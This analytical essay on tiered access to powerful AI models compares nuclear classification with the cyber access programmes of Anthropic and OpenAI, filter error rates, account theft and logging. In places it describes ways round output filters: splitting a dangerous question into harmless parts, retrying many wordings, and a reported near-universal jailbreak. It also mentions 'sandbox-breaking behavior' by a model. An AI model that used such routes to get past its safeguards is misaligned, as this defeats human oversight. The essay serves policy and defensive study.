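1. Assign the question to a subject area. Most questions are about harmless subjects and could go straight through. This step copies the Energy Department's classification guides and shares their weakness with unforeseen topics. Users can also split a dangerous question into parts that look harmless. A harmless question can also have a dangerous answer, as when the engineer at the isotope firm asked about separating isotopes for hospitals, so the operator should label the answer as well as the question.

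2. Hold the answer on the server if either label is sensitive. The Energy Department does something similar when it presumes that new information within the legal definition is secret until an official decides. The department can wait for that decision, but a customer with an intruder in its network needs help within minutes. The operator should therefore set a time limit, after which the customer gets a safer partial answer.

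3. Rate the answer by how much harm it could do and by what a reader would still need in order to misuse it. The nuclear system's levels measure only the expected harm, so they could put a warhead design and a working attack on common software at the same level, although far more people could use the attack. Both estimates will be rough, so a few broad categories would be better than a precise score.

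4. Match the rating to the customer's verified tier and purpose. This copies clearances and need-to-know, but no supervisor can vouch for a customer's need. The operator could ask for evidence from someone else, such as written permission from the owner of a computer system that the customer wants to test.

5. Deliver the answer with conditions. The operator would record who received it, forbid them to share it and set a date on which their permission expires. People with clearances sign non-disclosure agreements, and the wartime library at Los Alamos kept a list of who had received its secret documents. But someone who leaks nuclear secrets can go to prison, whereas a customer who shares an oracle's answer may lose only their account. An expiry date stops the customer from asking again but does not remove the answer from their notes.

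6. Schedule a review for wider release. The nuclear equivalent is declassification, which has no deadline for Restricted Data. An operator should instead set a date or name an event, such as the repair of a software flaw, and then consider releasing the answer to the next tier and eventually to everyone.

The operator would have to automate the first five steps for nearly all questions and reserve human reviewers for the few that software could not settle. Each step can also fail without anyone noticing. If the software gives an answer the wrong subject label, none of the later checks will happen.

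### One model with two names

Anthropic already gives different people different answers from a single system. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the limits removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Both can also act on a computer, so they are not pure oracles, and the limits apply to actions as well as answers.

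Fable 5's output filter consists of separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Shevlane warned about this way of copying a model. When the filter detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

TechSpot described this switch as silent, but Anthropic's announcement says the company tells users whenever it happens. A notice may help someone probing the filter, because it shows that they have asked about a guarded subject. But without one, a doctor might unknowingly rely on the weaker model's answer.

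Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, so it deliberately made the filter broad, and Fable 5 handed over most questions about biology and chemistry. The filter intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In a brief test, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would get round the filter for almost any request.

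The company also planned to let selected biology researchers use the model with the biology and chemistry limits removed but the cyber limits still in place. This is a form of compartmentalization, since permission in one subject gives no access to another. TechSpot's description of access to Mythos 5 as effectively "need-to-know" fits only loosely, because a Mythos customer gains access to a whole subject.

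Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement when it released new versions on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks protected nobody, but only Anthropic has the data to show this.

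Large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, even if Anthropic has not verified them for cyber work. The product scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. This is close to giving customers results instead of open access to the model, although a list of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous if stolen.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic combined its two programmes for cybersecurity specialists into one with three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that one earlier programme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, while the other loosened the limits on less powerful Claude models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the new rules.

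| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower |
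| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government |

All three tiers ban certain acts, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The tiers change only the cyber limits, so the ordinary biology filter still applies to a customer with Specialized Access.

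Individual applicants have to present a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations provide their registration details. Checking identities in advance would also make it easier to apply a rule like the government's June ban on foreign users, though only to enrolled customers.

The higher tiers require more evidence. A company's own attack-testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system has approved each test in advance. This is the closest the programme comes to a real need-to-know rule, because someone other than the tester approves the test. The team must also name its leader and give its approximate size, and the company can add only that team's members as users.

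Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of the tiers, in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking tasks. Without special access, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, it blocked none, and the model completed 34.

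That last figure, a success rate of 68%, is almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards, so Red Team customers had the model's full ability on these tasks. Only vetting, contracts and monitoring would stop a dishonest customer in that tier. The test also did not distinguish Red Team from Specialized Access, whose customers may work on far more dangerous systems.

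The benefits of sharing such answers appear to be large. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated high or critical in severity. The partners' count is imprecise because it comes from a survey of only some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, but its evidence for that multiple is much weaker than for the count.

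### OpenAI's separate cyber model

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would restrict the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, a general model, to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has one tier for defenders (Daybreak Blue) and another for authorised offensive work such as simulated attacks (Daybreak Red).

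In November OpenAI added a specialised model. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI first offered it to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" under its own safety framework, one level above the "High" it gave the previous cyber model.

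OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Keeping a separate model for the most dangerous work gives some of the protection of a compartment, because someone who got past Astra's filter would gain only Astra's cyber skills. Anthropic uses a single model for both Fable and Mythos, so someone who defeated Fable's filter would reach roughly what Mythos customers have.

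OpenAI said that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to produce working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, including 588 flaws that nobody had known about. It sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes. TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA. That is about $1,270 per flaw. At that price, withholding an oracle's answer that described such an attack would protect Linux users only until someone else ran a similar model on the same code.

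### The nuclear filter and its critic

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built an output filter for nuclear weapons information and announced it in August 2025, after the agency's specialists had spent more than a year testing Claude. The specialists gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. They wrote the list in a form they could share, so Anthropic's engineers could build the filter without learning the secrets it was meant to protect.

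Anthropic tested the filter on about 300 synthetic prompts rather than questions from real users, and reported an accuracy of about 96%. The filter detected 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms.

The filter raised no false alarms, but the test was too small for this to be very reassuring. If half of the prompts were harmless, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless questions would still have a 22% chance of making no mistakes on those 150. Synthetic prompts may also be easier to sort than real conversations, in which a novelist, a student and a bomb-maker might use the same words.

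Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if the model had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, the agency's failure to get dangerous answers from it would show only that the model lacked the information, not that the agency had asked all the right questions. She thought a filter built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient.

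Her argument is strong against treating the filter as proof that a model is safe, but weaker against the filter itself, because the agency's specialists know the real secrets and could include warning signs that no test of Claude had revealed. Outsiders cannot tell how far they did so. Her objection matters more for an oracle that can work out what its training left out, since specialists who tested a weaker model would not have seen the routes a stronger one might find.

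### Rare dangers among many questions

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people when dangerous questions are rare. Suppose an oracle receives 100 million questions, and one in a million is hazardous. That makes 100 hazardous questions and 99,999,900 harmless ones. A filter that detects 95% of the hazardous questions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce these results:

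| | Hazardous questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Answered | 5 | about 99.9 million |

About one blocked question in 1,050 is hazardous. If each question comes from a different person, the filter blocks 95 dangerous users and 100,000 innocent ones, and lets five dangerous users through. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the test of the nuclear filter was too small to rule out, the filter would block a million innocent users.

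Improving detection from 95% to 99% would stop four more dangerous questions but wouldn't help the 100,000 innocent users. Human reviewers could help them, but if the 100 million questions arrived every day, the operator would need about 5,200 full-time reviewers working at Oak Ridge's pace.

A second filter could check what the first one blocked. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would release all but about 100 of the harmless questions. It would also wrongly release about five of the 95 hazardous ones, doubling the number that got through to ten. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. If one filter blocks a nuclear engineering student's homework because it looks dangerous, another is likely to block it too, so the number of harmless questions still blocked would be much higher than 100.

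Tiered access could reduce wrongful blocks by giving verified users a looser filter. The innocent people a filter blocks are disproportionately people such as nurses, security staff and biology students, who ask far more questions on guarded subjects than most people do. If three-quarters of the 100,000 could get verified, and the looser filter let their questions through, the operator would wrongly block only 25,000 questions. But a dangerous person who got verified would face the same looser filter, so the vetting would have to make up for the lost detection.

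The example also assumes that people ask only once. If each attempt has a 95% chance of being detected, someone who tries 14 wordings of a question has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. If the operator suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. But an honest security researcher might easily be blocked three times in a morning, so the operator should offer verification before it suspends anyone.

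### One question about the power grid

Suppose a customer asks an oracle whether a program that controls equipment at electricity substations has any serious flaws. The oracle finds one that nobody has reported. The operator labels the answer as concerning both software and energy infrastructure, and holds it. An attacker might use the flaw to cut off power to a city, and would need only a computer, some skill and a way into the utility's network. The answer therefore gets a strict rating, and what the customer receives depends on who they are.

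| Customer | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| A member of the public | General advice on how utilities protect such programs and how to report a suspected flaw, with nothing about whether this program has one |
| The security team of a utility that uses the program (Defense Access) | A warning that its version has a flaw, with help in looking for signs of an intruder and in isolating the equipment until a repair is ready |
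| A testing firm with the utility's written permission (Red Team Access) | Help in testing whether an intruder could reach the control system from the utility's office computers, but no attack on the control system itself |
| An organisation authorised to test power grids (Specialized Access) | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw on an isolated copy of the system and to check that a repair works |

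These boundaries are illustrative but follow the rules of Anthropic's programme. Defense Access lets an organisation confirm flaws in systems it owns or maintains. Anthropic says this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. According to Help Net Security, the filter still blocks Red Team customers from testing high-risk safety systems.

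A member of the public who asks the oracle about a program must get the same reply whether or not the program has a flaw. If the oracle said "no serious flaws" about safe programs and declined to comment on the others, every refusal would show attackers which program to target. People with access to nuclear secrets follow a similar rule when they decline to comment on published material suspected of containing Restricted Data. Under this rule, the oracle cannot reassure honest users about safe software.

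The program's maker does not appear in the table because it hasn't asked anything. It needs the full answer more urgently than any customer does, so the operator should send it the details and a proposed repair at once. The nuclear system has no good model for this, because cleared people normally have to request information and show a need for it.

Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, much as Soviet readers compared two editions of the Smyth Report. Utilities may take months to install the repair because they cannot easily switch off their equipment. The operator should therefore base wider release of the details on how many utilities have installed the repair, not on when the maker publishes it.

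### Release by committee

Some answers are too important or too strange for a filter and a table of tiers to handle. OpenAI has faced this problem with its Yang–Mills proof. The proof is not dangerous, but the company is keeping it private until its committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct.

An operator could borrow several features of this arrangement for dangerous answers. A few specialists would see the whole answer, the public would know that a committee exists, and the company would not decide alone. The committee could also check whether an answer is correct before anyone debates whether it is dangerous.

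However, judging whether an answer is dangerous is harder than judging whether it is correct. Physicists can agree on what a correct proof is, and if they are unsure they can safely ask more colleagues or publish it and wait for others to find the mistake. A committee assessing a dangerous method has no agreed test for whether it is safe to publish, and each extra reader might leak it. The committee would also need different members, because specialists in the subject can say whether a method works, but the people who would have to defend against it, such as vaccine developers or network engineers, can better judge how long they need to prepare.

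OpenAI's announcement did no harm by telling rivals that a proof exists, but merely learning that a weapon is possible could help them, as Hiroshima showed. A committee on dangerous answers might therefore have to conceal what it was considering, and outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the public or the company. To help them judge, the committee could publish the number of answers it withheld in each broad subject and let an outside auditor with access to the answers check a sample.

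A committee is also slow. At Oak Ridge's rate of 50 pages an hour, reading the 1,147 pages of the Yang–Mills proof once would take about 23 hours, and checking it would take far longer. Five people could handle a few such cases a year. They would be more useful if they set rules for whole subjects, heard appeals from customers and reviewed only the most serious answers themselves.

### Who the tiers leave out

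Critics can fairly object that tiers favour large organisations, especially American ones. In Anthropic's programme, only organisations can have Red Team or Specialized Access, and the US government helps review the top tier. Applicants for either must run background checks and use devices they control. In October Anthropic listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. An honest power company in an authoritarian country might be refused on both grounds.

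Anthropic has made some concessions, which help small defenders more than foreign ones. Individuals and volunteers who maintain open-source software can obtain Defense Access, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year's registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their programs. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

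Shevlane anticipated the worry that structured access would concentrate power in AI companies. He replied that publishing a model lets anyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Publishing may also strengthen people who are already powerful, since employees cannot use surveillance software on their employer. He thought governments or independent bodies should set the rules for access, and that one organisation might host many developers' models and apply common standards.

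This is a good answer to people who want to publish everything, but it doesn't justify letting the operator choose its customers, and US government involvement makes the problem worse for everyone else. An independent body that included foreign specialists could review refusals, although it would need to see the reasons for them, some of which may be secret.

Some security researchers in the lower tiers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. An operator that already tests whether open models can rediscover its withheld answers could loosen the limits on the defensive tier wherever those models succeed. The complaint is weaker for answers that no open model can yet give.

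### Stolen and resold accounts

A verified account is valuable to anyone who would fail the vetting. A criminal might steal one, buy one from a dishonest employee or set up a real company to qualify. A spy at a weapons laboratory had to get past guards and colleagues, whereas a thief with a stolen login can ask questions from another continent.

Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its upper two tiers, so a user cannot give the login away by typing a password into a fake website. It will also require them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. Limits of 75 and 25 users also reduce the number of accounts worth stealing. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies again. Customers need separate approval to use their access to serve clients. In an approved service, the customer's own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished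 work.

These controls work better against thieves than against disloyal employees, who can copy answers by hand. But unlike the firms Khan stole from, the operator would have a log of every answer a stolen account had received, so it could warn the owners of the affected systems the same day. It could also notice that an account at a water company had begun asking about banks. A thief who kept to the account's usual subjects might escape notice for some time.

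### What the operator can see

Logs kept to detect theft also record what honest customers are doing. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days by default. It says it does not train models on this data, records every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A utility that uses the system to find its own weaknesses still leaves a list of them with another company. A thief or a hostile government might value that list more than any single answer.

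Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the possibility that the American government could see the data too. It notes that the 30 days match the period in Executive Order 14409, which lets developers share models with the government before release. This is weak evidence, because the order concerns early access to models, not customers' questions. But a court or an agency could still demand the company's records, which is a reason to keep fewer of them.

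Shevlane notes that developers can monitor use while preserving privacy. Software could search the logs for signs of misuse and show a person only the suspicious parts. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. The operator would then have no central store that a thief could steal, but would depend on customers to preserve evidence that might incriminate their own staff.

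Until that system is ready, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the verification programme for internal work without any data being kept. This protects their secrets well but leaves Anthropic no record to examine if one of them misuses the model. A better compromise might be to encrypt the logs and split the key between the customer and an independent auditor, so that neither could read them alone. The auditor would need the power to make the customer cooperate after an incident.

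Nobody monitors the operator in the same way. Its staff can ask the unfiltered oracle anything, which is the kind of power that worried Bostrom. An operator could require its executives and researchers to show a need to know, as the Energy Department does regardless of rank. It could also log their questions and let the auditor read the logs without the company's permission.
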